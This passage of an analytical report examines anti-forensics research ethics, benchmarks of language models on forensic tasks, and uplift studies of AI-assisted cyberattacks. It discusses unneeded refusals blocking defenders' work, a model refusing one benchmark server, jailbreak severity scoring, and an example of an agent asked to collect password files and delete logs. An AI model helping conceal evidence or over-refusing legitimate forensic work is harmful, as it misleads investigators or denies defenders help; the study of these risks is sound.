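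Investigators can also use findings about how to interpret traces immediately, without help from the software's maker. An examiner who reads that installing a program can create an entry resembling a launch will stop reporting such entries as launches. An examiner who reads that someone can falsify a record will look for a second record to confirm it. But a newly published check helps only if examiners have time to run it. The Grugq told Berinato that London's police examiners had once had two days for each computer, so an attack did not need to be perfect if it took longer than that to unravel.

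The comparison with software flaws fails when it comes to repair. When someone reports a weakness in Windows, Microsoft considers whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to warrant a security update. If either answer is no, Microsoft by default considers a change for a later version and issues no security update. One such boundary separates users, so a flaw that let one employee secretly alter another's data could qualify for an update. An administrator's power to alter the machine's own records normally would not, because Microsoft treats administrators as being in control of a device's security. Microsoft's criteria do not mention forensic traces, but they give little reason to expect an update whenever a researcher shows that an administrator can change one.

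There may be no bug to fix, because many of these records exist for speed or convenience and people have ordinary reasons to clear them. When software has a flaw, the vendor, the computer's owner and the defender usually all want it patched. In an investigation, however, the owner may be the person hiding traces. Making records impossible to delete would help the investigator by taking control away from the vendor's customer.

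Keeping protected copies of records elsewhere is still the more realistic remedy. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1070 Indicator Removal*, which matches security controls to the removal of traces, lists protection of audit records as a safeguard. It calls for cloud providers and their customers to protect their logs independently, with strict access controls and isolated storage. This costs less than replacing every lock in a building, but organisations have to arrange it one at a time, much as locks have to be replaced one building at a time.

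Flaws in forensic software are an exception. Wundram and colleagues found an attack on a product whose maker could change it, so the usual practice of warning the vendor before publishing suits this case well.

For artefacts, whether these factors favour publication depends on the finding. Research on what a record means and when it misleads probably helps investigators more than people concealing their activity, because investigators can use it immediately to avoid mistakes. A new, easy way to falsify a record probably helps the concealers more, at least until examiners learn to check for it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only security benefits, but publishing forensic research also has a large legal benefit, because it shows courts that a defendant could have been framed. To warn lawyers against relying on digital evidence alone, two papers in the 2026 survey explored how someone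 could manufacture a false digital alibi or automate actions that incriminate an innocent person.

### Publishing the countermeasure and withholding the tool

One compromise is to publish an attack together with a way to detect it, as many of the 30 papers on both subjects did. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, does something similar in its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its *Behavioral Detection of Indicator Removal Across Platforms* (2025) pairs the removal of traces with ways to detect it. Sometimes the detection method appears in a separate paper. *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, by Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, presents methods to expose an attacker who makes a picture appear to come from someone else's camera.

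People who want to hide traces can also learn from a published detector what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the example of Grover, a system that generates fake news articles. Its makers found that when they used a detector to filter its output, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. Forensic examiners can retrain too, but more slowly than a detector. In the forensic literature, Schneider and colleagues found more work on countermeasures than on attacks, but they leave it to future research to establish whether the countermeasures neutralise the attacks.

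Some defensive information is much less useful to people who want to hide evidence. Conlan and colleagues calculated hashes for 2,780 installation-related files from the tools they had collected. An examiner can compare these with hashes of the files on a suspect's disk and learn that such a tool was there, but nobody can learn from the hashes how to hide anything. Conlan and colleagues called for others to create and maintain fuller sets, which is necessary because a new version of a program usually has new hashes.

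A second compromise is to describe a weakness but withhold working software. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to matter most to less capable attackers, because capable ones can rebuild it from the description. Schneider and colleagues likewise recommend building proofs of concept instead of full services, along with responsible disclosure, attention to ethics and involvement of the people the research is for. This seems the best supported of the restrictions, because investigators still learn about the weakness while the least skilled concealers don't get software they could not write themselves. However, other researchers cannot easily check a result without the software behind it, and Schneider and colleagues list the shortage of public software and datasets among the field's limitations. The restriction also protects less if a language model can turn the description into a program, so it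 is important to know what models add to public sources.

Researchers could go further and share sensitive findings only with trusted colleagues, an option that Shevlane and Dafoe mention. In forensics, this works better for warning investigators than for producing evidence, because expert witnesses eventually have to disclose the methods they rely on.

### Legitimate reasons to leave no trace

Often no investigator is involved, yet all these rules assume that the investigator is the one who deserves protection. Garfinkel (2005) wrote *Antiforensic Tools* for companies that needed to know whether data they had erased could be recovered, a reasonable concern for anyone who sells or discards a computer. A company cannot judge this risk without knowing what deletion leaves behind.

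For some people, the investigator is the threat. Böhme and Kirchner give the example of a whistle-blower who sends a picture through an anonymous channel. The anonymity is useless if forensic analysis can link the picture to the sender's camera. Activists, journalists and members of persecuted minorities face the same problem with the devices they carry. Protection from persecution is the main motive in the few surveyed papers that develop anti-forensics to help the people who use it.

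Compelled disclosure is a harder case. Some legal systems can force people to hand over the keys to their own encrypted data. In one of the surveyed papers, from 2011, Goh, Leong and Yeo responded with a system that offers plausible deniability, which lets users credibly deny that certain data exists. They appealed to the right against self-incrimination, but also said they wanted to show law enforcement the implications of such a system. Schneider and colleagues list plausible deniability among the legitimate uses of this research, especially under autocratic governments. Elsewhere, they give the use of deniable encryption to hide evidence as an example of anti-forensics in the narrow sense. Both descriptions are fair, because dissidents and fraudsters can use the same technique.

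The rule that every attack should come with a countermeasure is weaker for techniques that protect privacy. Secret police can use a published detector as easily as fraud investigators can, and it could expose the people the technique was meant to protect. But unless independent researchers try to break the technique, those people may rely for their safety on one that does not work. Researchers who design these techniques therefore need to publish tests of them and tell users plainly where they fail, even though investigators will read the same results.

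## How much do language models know about artefacts?

In 2023 five researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on forensic questions and described the results in *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation*. They knew of no earlier original research on language models in the field. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiments are still instructive because the model made several kinds of mistakes.

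The researchers first asked GPT-4 how to find out whether a particular user had downloaded a file to a Windows 10 computer. It suggested checking the file's metadata, the browser history, the downloads folder and the event and network logs. When they said they suspected the file had come through Skype rather than a browser, it described where Skype kept its conversation history.

They then asked how to tell whether a user had run a program. The first answer was sensible but incomplete, so they asked three times whether they should consider anything else, and GPT-4 added more each time. The AmCache, which Lagny considers widely neglected, appeared only in the third answer. The fourth contained links to forensic programs, some of them dead. GPT-4 credited two of these programs to a developer who has published similarly named tools, but not those two.

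GPT-4's answers about cloud storage were similarly mixed. It listed reasonable places to look, but when the researchers pressed it for exact locations, some were right and others did not exist. They concluded that it relied too heavily on event logs, and that an investigator who did not already know about other records might miss them.

GPT-4 did worse with raw data. The researchers gave it a list of running programs that included an obvious connection to an attacker's machine. It missed the connection, even when they asked specifically about that type, and recognised it only after they named the program responsible. In another test, they added the word "hacker" to the comment on an access key. Such comments have no effect, but GPT-4 flagged the key as suspicious and referred to a user named "hacker" who did not exist.

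Finally, they showed GPT-4 the same network packet 100 times and asked what type of record it contained. It was wrong every time, giving one type 80 times, another 19 times and a third once. Each time, it found the right field in the packet but misinterpreted it. The packet came from an attack using Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in 2014 that GPT-4 could explain in detail.

### Recalling facts and interpreting evidence

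A model needs recall to explain Heartbleed and interpretation to recognise it in a packet. On the shared office computer, it would use recall to state that Windows keeps a launch counter for each user. It would need interpretation to work out that one entry with a count of one came from installing the copying program, not from running it. A third ability is acting as an agent, which means choosing and carrying out steps on a machine or a copy of its disk, using the results of each step to decide the next. Agents also need recall and interpretation, but they can make up for gaps in recall by checking what is on the machine.

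Recall is the easiest of the three to test. For *DFIR-Metric*, Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) wrote 700 multiple-choice questions based on professional certifications and official documents. Experts spent 200 hours reviewing them and rewrote the ambiguous ones, including one about where Windows keeps deleted files, which depends on the version. Fourteen models answered each question three times, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.75% correct and answered 89.34% of the questions correctly all three times. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, averaged 56% but was right all three times on only 26%, which suggests it often guessed.

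Specialised training can improve a small model's answers. *ForensicLLM* (Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) adapted the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The resulting model runs on a single consumer graphics card, so investigators can use it without sending case data to an outside company. It was trained on about 10,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 generated from 1,082 journal papers, and on a reviewed collection of 1,390 artefacts. A larger model graded answers to 2,244 test questions from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency and style. ForensicLLM averaged 2.75 and the original Llama model 2.38. Giving the original model relevant passages from the papers raised its average to 2.63, a gain about two-thirds as large as ForensicLLM's.

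ForensicLLM cited a source in all but one of its answers, but in 300 of them (13%) neither the author nor the title matched the passages it had received. *ForensicsData* (Chakir and Lahsen-Cherif, 2025) has since provided more than 5,000 further items for training such models, drawn from malware reports.

Recall tests are a poor guide to how well a model interprets evidence. The second part of *DFIR-Metric* consisted of 150 challenges, such as finding a hidden message in encoded data or working out an attacker's actions from a log. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a skipped question scored zero. GPT-4.1, which had done so well on the multiple-choice questions, got 47 right and 103 wrong without skipping any. GPT-4o got 46 right but skipped 18, so it finished with the best score, which was still negative. The models had to answer from a single prompt and could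 not run code, which is a severe handicap for such tasks.

For the third part, the models had to write a program that would search a disk image for particular text, using a test that NIST designed for commercial forensic software. Nine models attempted about 500 searches each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded five times, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each, and the other six never. Many of the programs contained coding errors and would not run. Others found the right text but failed because of a misplaced bracket or a missing label in the output. The models were unreliable at writing a finished forensic program, but they may still have known something about how to search a disk. Cherif and colleagues gave partial credit for steps such as choosing the right search term, and on that measure GPT-4.1 scored 39%.

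They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, although such models already existed. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (2025), a framework for testing forensic software, also evaluates AI-written code.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2025), a case study, reports much better results, but on an easier task. The data came from a Samsung phone prepared for a forensics competition. Ordinary software extracted the phone's databases, and GPT-4 then searched 2,000 rows for items such as names, email addresses, times and searches. It picked out 42 items, of which 40 were correct. The study also reports that the model found 100% of the relevant items, but this figure assumes that it missed none. Only GPT-4 was tested, so the results don't show how newer models would perform.

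The model's errors are more informative than its percentages. Four of the 72 connections between items were wrong. The model connected one email address to Twitter without any log to support the link, and it assigned a time to Twitter because the record lacked the information needed to place it. Both the address and the time were on the phone, so an investigator who checked only that they existed would have missed these mistakes about what the suspect had been doing.

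Researchers were slow to agree on how to test any of this. In *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field and described many promising uses, such as sorting messages and finding links between suspects. They also discussed invented facts, bias and the difficulty of explaining a model's conclusions. But some of their claims were speculative. For example, they suggested that models could have transformed the FBI's examination of the phone of the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, but they did not test a model on anything comparable. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) observed that the field had mostly produced case studies and lacked a standard way to measure performance. They proposed a standard method for timeline analysis, in which investigators put events from many records in order.

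### Models that investigate for themselves

Newer tests let the model use tools, which is closer to how an examiner works. For *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built an agent that could run forensic programs, read their output and try again. They tested it with 11 models on 25 incidents from platforms that train junior security analysts. Solutions to these exercises are available online, so the researchers renamed files and reworded descriptions to make memorised answers less useful. They also removed hints from the questions, asking, for instance, whether there was any evidence of scanning rather than which address had scanned the network.

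Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident, followed by GPT-5 with 81%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 58%. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model that ForensicLLM adapted, scored 7%. Even Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents, often because one early mistake made the answers that depended on it wrong.

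The part closest to operating-system artefacts had seven incidents in which the agent examined copies of memory or disks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87% on the easy incidents and 85% on the medium ones, but only 33% on the single hard one, where its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 53%. The hard incident had only 15 questions, so a gap of three answers is weak evidence that the newer model was worse at difficult cases.

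The largest of these tests on compromised machines is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers attacked ten of their own cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and saved a copy of each disk. They gave an agent each copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had set off an alert. The rest had left traces that the agent could find only by searching the disk.

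The researchers tested 23 models with the same agent software. Three models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints, awarding points for finding a problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying its cause. A security expert marked a sample without seeing these grades and agreed closely with them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest detection score, 79.0%, but this excludes one server it refused to work on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% on all ten servers.

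The models scored lowest on silent traces, the changes that let an attacker keep access after a restart or clean-up. They averaged 59% for detecting these, compared with 75% for malicious programs, files and network addresses. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to follow the alerts and seldom searched the whole machine. A conventional scanner scored 2% on the same changes because it only compared the disk with a list of known patterns.

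Some of the difficulty came from poor method. When the researchers gave the agents written routines based on how human incident responders work, with no information about the particular servers, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score for those hidden changes rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's score fell by 12 percentage points on one server, probably because it stopped after working through the categories on its list.

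| Test | Ability | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 multiple-choice questions, 2025 | Recall | GPT-4.1 | Right all three times on 89% |
| 150 challenges, 2025 | Interpretation | GPT-4.1 | 47 correct |
| About 500 disk searches, 2025 | Writing a forensic program | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 correct |
| 2,000 rows of phone data, 2025 | Interpretation | GPT-4 (only model tested) | 40 of 42 extracted items correct |
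| 25 incidents, 2026 | Acting as an agent | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% on average, 8 incidents fully correct |
| 10 compromised servers, 2026 | Acting as an agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% for detection, on nine servers |

Newer models have superseded every model in the table, so the figures are best read as a record of progress. In particular, the near-zero result for disk searches does not show a limit on what models can do today. The tasks also differ too much for the results to form a single trend. The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more reliable because both worked on the same incidents with the same agent.

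Later tests use other kinds of evidence. *DiagChain* (August 2026) has agents reconstruct attacks from clean, noisy and raw versions of logs. Its answer key cites only 12% of the pieces of evidence in the benchmark. Some of the other 88% may still be relevant, because the raw logs may contain unlabelled signs of an attack, so an agent could be right about something the key leaves out.

In November, *AMLBench* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on real cryptocurrency thefts. Tracing the money stolen from the exchange Bybit took 354 calls and about seven million tokens, the word fragments that models process. This is large-scale forensic work, but the evidence is a public ledger of payments, so the test does not directly measure how well GPT-6 Astra can interpret a Windows launch record.

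### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the benchmarks described here measures anti-forensic ability, meaning how well a model could help somebody hide, remove or falsify traces without an examiner noticing.

They barely measure the ability to detect such interference either. Jajodia and colleagues assume that the evidence is intact. Their test includes 39 questions about "defense evasion", the ways attackers avoid detection, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each answered 74% of these correctly. But 23 of the 39 come from malware analysis, where the usual difficulty is disguised code. In *SecRespond*, the attack on one of the ten servers included removing traces, but none of the 52 abilities the benchmark scores is specifically about noticing that a log or other record is missing.

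A model could be good at finding traces and still give poor help with hiding them, or the reverse, so scores for finding traces are a poor substitute for the missing measurement of help with concealment. An agent in *SecRespond* had to discover what an intruder had done, whereas people who want to hide their own actions already know what they did, which makes their task easier. But their task is also harder in some ways, because altering a running system creates new traces, as the students in the timestamp experiment found.

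However, recall matters both to investigators and to people hiding their traces, and the evidence that models have it is stronger. By 2025 the leading models could answer most certification questions, and some students in the timestamp experiment had learned about artefacts partly by asking AI systems. Current models can very likely explain the common Windows artefacts well, but this evidence does not show how much they add to what search engines and manuals already provide.

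### Who suffers from a model's mistakes?

The same wrong answer from a language model can affect an investigator and a person hiding traces very differently. If the model invents a record, both lose a few minutes looking for it, and the person hiding traces may leave new ones in the process. If the model omits a real record, the investigator may still find it with forensic software that extracts every record of a known kind, or hear of it from a colleague. The person hiding traces may not learn of it until an investigator produces it.

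This difference protects investigations only when investigators check the answers. In the ForensicLLM study by Sharma and colleagues, 32 people, most of them researchers or forensic examiners, questioned the models and rated their answers. Participants with more than six years' experience in forensics rated the answers more harshly, while less experienced ones generally found them more useful and relevant, so the people least able to spot a mistake were the most satisfied. One participant noticed an incorrect answer and traced the error to the research paper the model had cited, so checking only the citation would have made the wrong answer look right.

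Errors of interpretation are the most dangerous for investigators because they can fit the data, whereas a wrong location is exposed as soon as somebody looks there. If a model's output misidentified the installation entry on the office computer as a launch, the investigator would still find the entry. An employee who never ran the program may then suffer, and would have to rely on the investigator or a defence expert to test the interpretation against other records.

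Asking the model again is a weak check for either side. GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer about the network packet 80 times out of 100, so someone who asked five times would probably have grown more confident in it. Better models can also give fewer warnings when they fail. In tests by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 failed less often overall, but nearly all of its failures were wrong answers rather than questions it gave up on.

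As models improve, they omit less, and this affects the person hiding traces more than the investigator. The earlier toy calculation with ten traces shows why. Suppose that a model names each of the ten kinds of record with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the investigator needs to learn of any two while the person hiding traces needs to learn of all ten.

| Chance that the model names each record | It names at least two | It names all ten |
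|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

A mediocre model already gives this investigator enough to start with, so further improvement adds little. Someone hiding traces gets almost no help from such a model, but benefits greatly from the last few percentage points of improvement. The protection from models' omissions can therefore look solid for several generations and then shrink quickly.

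The table overstates the danger in one way, because central copies of logs remain and records can still contradict each other even if someone has a complete list of artefacts. It also understates how much a better model helps investigators, who need to interpret artefacts correctly as well as name them.

The assumption that different models' omissions are independent is also doubtful. Models learn from much the same public text, so they probably tend to omit the same obscure records, and asking a second model may not fill the gap. These omissions help an investigator only if the investigator has a source of knowledge that the other side's model lacks, such as experience with the obscure record or software that extracts it. An investigator who relies on a similar model is likely to overlook the same trace that the other side left behind.

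Agents could weaken the protection further. A person who only reads a model's answer cannot easily tell what it left out, but an agent with access to the machine can compare the answer with what is on the machine, much as an investigator does. The agents in *SecRespond* were still poor at looking for things no alert had flagged. The improvement from a written routine suggests that part of this weakness may disappear even without a better model.

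## How much does a model add to what is already public?

A person who asks a chatbot which records show that a program ran could have found the answer in a forensic manual. Uplift is only what the chatbot adds to such sources, so it depends on the person as much as on the model. An examiner gains nothing from a very knowledgeable model if they already know what it knows, but somebody who would otherwise have given up may gain a lot from even a mediocre one.

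*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as the expected harm from misuse when people have an AI assistant minus the expected harm when they don't. The calculation includes how long people keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift in cyberattacks. Efficacy uplift makes an attempt more likely to succeed, volume uplift increases the number of attempts, and target uplift lets attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. An invented example shows why volume uplift matters for concealment. Suppose 100 people a year try to hide something on a work computer and 20 succeed. A model that raises the success rate to 25% adds five successes. If it also makes the job look easy enough that 200 people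 try, 50 succeed, and 25 of the 30 extra successes come from people who would not have tried before.

How much uplift is too much is a separate, unsettled question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose danger thresholds refer to "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and criticises the developer for never specifying how much uplift is material.

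### How researchers measure uplift

Controlled trials come closest to the definition. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. The trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and the models in them are often out of date by publication. They also cannot measure volume uplift, because the researchers tell everyone to attempt the task. Volunteers also lack a real offender's motive and fear of getting caught.

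Experts can estimate the effects of attacks that nobody could ethically stage. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and asked how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of these, a ransomware attack on smaller companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models took the experts' place for the other eight. Human and model estimates agreed fairly well on probabilities but not on quantities, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the models' estimate. One human expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. It seems wise to follow Murray and colleagues' advice not to base decisions on their exact numbers.

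Capability tests run models without human participants. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. Such tests are quick to repeat with each new model, but without a comparison group they measure only what a model can do, not what it adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, warns that they can err in both directions. A model's score may be too high because it saw the test during training, or too low because it failed at something that a person working with it could easily have fixed.

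### What the trials of cyberattacks found

The most useful trial is one that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing technical skill attempted a series of security challenges, three of which required a complete attack. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

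A trial of this size could miss a worthwhile amount of help from the model. With 157 people in two equal groups and about half of them succeeding, a difference has to exceed roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the threshold rises when the researchers divide people by skill.

The novices improved mostly on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than they helped with every step. The models' safeguards also held participants back. Half of those with AI access met refusals, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups, so the trial measured uplift from models that sometimes refused to help.

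Within a month of the publication of RAND's first study, a second made its results out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out steps on a computer, using models available in April 2026. It solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers supplied no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. In the first study, human participants had worked for up to eight hours with chatbots from August 2025 and had almost never solved the harder challenges. The second study had no control group, but the first can serve as a rough one. If hardly anybody could do the task before, and an agent now does it for anybody who can install the software, the uplift on that task is large.

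Evaluators are now running out of harder tests. In December 2026 two OpenAI models completed AISI's hardest test, which simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) puts the time at five hours.

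Three other comparisons help show who gains. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, using either model-written code or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second, task-by-task analysis also found that they got further, but the difference was not statistically significant.

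*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) studied reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Examiners do this to malicious software, so it is closer to investigation than to attack. The experiment recorded 109 hours of work by 24 experts and 24 novices. The third comparison comes from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents. Teams were not assigned to use AI at random, so those that used it may have differed in other ways.

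| Comparison | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues, completing the easiest attack | 18 percentage points more likely with AI | 5 points more likely |
| Aguirre and colleagues, speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Che and colleagues, progress through tasks | Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best | Smaller gains |
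| Basque, rate of understanding software | Doubled | Almost no change |

The pattern is plausible, because novices have more gaps in their knowledge for a model to fill. The Hack The Box contest is poor evidence for or against it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the gains as larger for experienced teams.

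There is also a limit to how far a model can help people catch up with experts. According to a summary of the reverse-engineering experiment, EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), people still need knowledge of the field to check the model's answers.

Two biology trials show how much the benefit of a model depends on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answering questions and working at a computer were about four times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and 5.2% of those with models completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Knowing what to do was not enough in the laboratory, and the students who altered timestamps on a running computer had a similar problem,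 since most of their later difficulties were practical. But an agent can operate a computer, while a chatbot cannot do laboratory work, so the laboratory result is less reassuring about digital evidence than it might seem.

### What follows for hiding evidence

None of these studies reports how much a model helps people conceal evidence. Aguirre and colleagues tested network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Murray and colleagues come closest to an estimate. In their modelling, uplift is greater for gaining entry, running malicious code and causing damage than for the other eleven stages of attack in MITRE's catalogue. One of those eleven is defence evasion, which includes removing traces. This is weak evidence that language models help less with concealment, because simulated experts supplied most of the estimates and defence evasion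 also covers much else, such as disguising malicious code.

Records of what people ask models for do not show how much the answers add to what is already public. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity. Defence evasion appeared in 84.4% of them, so there is plenty of demand for it, but a person can ask a model for help and receive nothing that a search would not have found.

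Someone hiding their traces for the first time probably gains more from a model's explanations than a professional intruder does. The trials found that less experienced people gained more in several kinds of technical work. The likely reason is that models fill gaps in knowledge, which applies to forensic artefacts as well.

An agent's success at attacks does not show that it can also conceal its traces. In most of these challenges the attacker has to retrieve hidden text, so an agent knows when it has won and can keep trying until then, whereas someone hiding traces gets no such signal. The tests also don't measure stealth. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so an agent that leaves traces everywhere scores as well as a careful one.

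Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same machine, which saved it time and money. The earlier model had evidently left something behind. Investigators might find that useful, though Sperisen and colleagues point out that it could also make an attack harder to attribute, since two intruders' work would be mixed. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. A test of concealment would also need examiners, as in the Erlangen forgery experiments.

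### A baseline that moves

The same answer from a model can give attackers less uplift over time as more information becomes public. Anthropic accounts for this in a draft scale, published in 2026, for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. One of the scale's four factors is capability gain, scored from zero to four, which measures how far the model's output takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. Output that is often wrong scores lower because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, regardless of how widely the jailbreak works or how easy it is to find.

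Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had used a jailbroken model to find it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If somebody gets a model to find it today, the gain is zero, because it is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the difference in gain comes entirely from the change in the baseline.

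By this reasoning, a model that explains the per-user launch record on Windows adds no capability, since Singh and Singh described the record in 2017 and forensic software routinely extracts it. A model that discovered an undocumented record, or a new and reliable way to falsify a known one, would add more until somebody published the finding.

The comparison with Log4Shell fails in one respect. Publicity about that flaw led software makers and their customers to repair it, so the danger fell along with the capability gain. Publishing the details of a launch record also reduces what a model can add, but the record remains as easy to remove as before. A score of zero therefore means that the model makes no difference, though the information may still be harmful.

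The scale also gives most weight to output that helps experts as well as novices. That suits attacks on well-defended companies but suits forensic artefacts less well, because the person with something to hide may be an ordinary employee who does not know what the textbook says.

It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other AI models. Anthropic tries to block its model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is more willing to let it find the rest. This makes sense for a single company, since refusing what a competitor's model will do mostly inconveniences its own users. But if every company measures its model against everyone else's, each can conclude that its model adds nothing, even when the models together have changed what a novice can do. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to the same reasoning in researchers who published because somebody else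 would. A company can avoid this mistake by comparing its model both with other models and with manuals and search engines alone.

### Is it all public anyway?

People who think models should answer questions about artefacts freely often argue that the answers are already public. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, suggesting that answering a technically simple request may give users nothing meaningful beyond what an internet search offers.

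The argument no longer holds in their own example, where a model is asked to collect files that probably contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the log of what happened. Security experts rated the technical complexity low to moderate, since these are mostly standard operations, but judged that the model would contribute meaningfully to an attack because it would carry out the core steps itself.

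Attackers seem to find AI useful even for familiar methods. According to theCUBE Research, the telecoms company Verizon found in its 2026 review of data breaches that fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. TechTarget lists "forensic cleanup" among the basic tasks for which attackers in the same review used AI. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's judgement that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", along with its warning that this may soon be out of date. So nearly everything in these cases was already public, and using models for it could have saved attackers a great deal of effort or only a little.

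A model could save its user work in several ways. A manual describes a record in general terms, so the reader has to work out whether it exists on their version of the system and whether it would have captured what they did. A model can pick out the relevant records for them, as GPT-4 did when researchers mentioned Skype. This helps an investigator with an unfamiliar program as much as it helps someone hiding their activity.

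Completeness matters more to the person hiding traces than to the investigator. The public knowledge is scattered across manuals, papers and practitioners' blogs, and a reader cannot tell when they have found it all. A model that listed nearly all of it in one answer would add something even if every item were decades old. Nobody seems to have tested whether current models do this, or whether their lists are better than those a patient person could compile with a search engine.

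The evidence on speed is slightly better. The RAND trial found speed-ups, as expected, but they were not statistically significant. Speed would matter most to somebody who has just heard that an inquiry is coming. An employee in that position might have only an evening, while the students in the timestamp experiment had two weeks.

The most serious objection concerns agents, which can do the work that a public explanation leaves to the reader. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on programs written by more skilled people, while an agent can now write and run one on demand. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous operation in their data used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed in having an agent that linked the steps together and carried them out. It is unclear, though, how well agents deal with the new traces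 that their own changes create.

However, anti-forensic tools existed long before chatbots, and people can use them to wipe data without understanding artefacts. A model's explanation must therefore add almost nothing to this kind of crude concealment. A model could help more with careful falsification, but this is also where there is the least evidence about how well models perform.

The argument therefore holds up well for a general explanation of a well-documented record. It is weaker for a plan that fits one person's machine and circumstances, and weaker still for an agent that carries out that plan, even if every fact involved is in a textbook.

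Refusing to give the general explanation also has a downside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a dual-use dilemma in which overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders because helpful and harmful uses are hard to tell apart. It names incident response as an example of work whose methods also serve attackers. The report finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but describes it as uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. If a textbook explanation barely helps someone hide their traces, a model that withholds it mainly inconveniences students and examiners.

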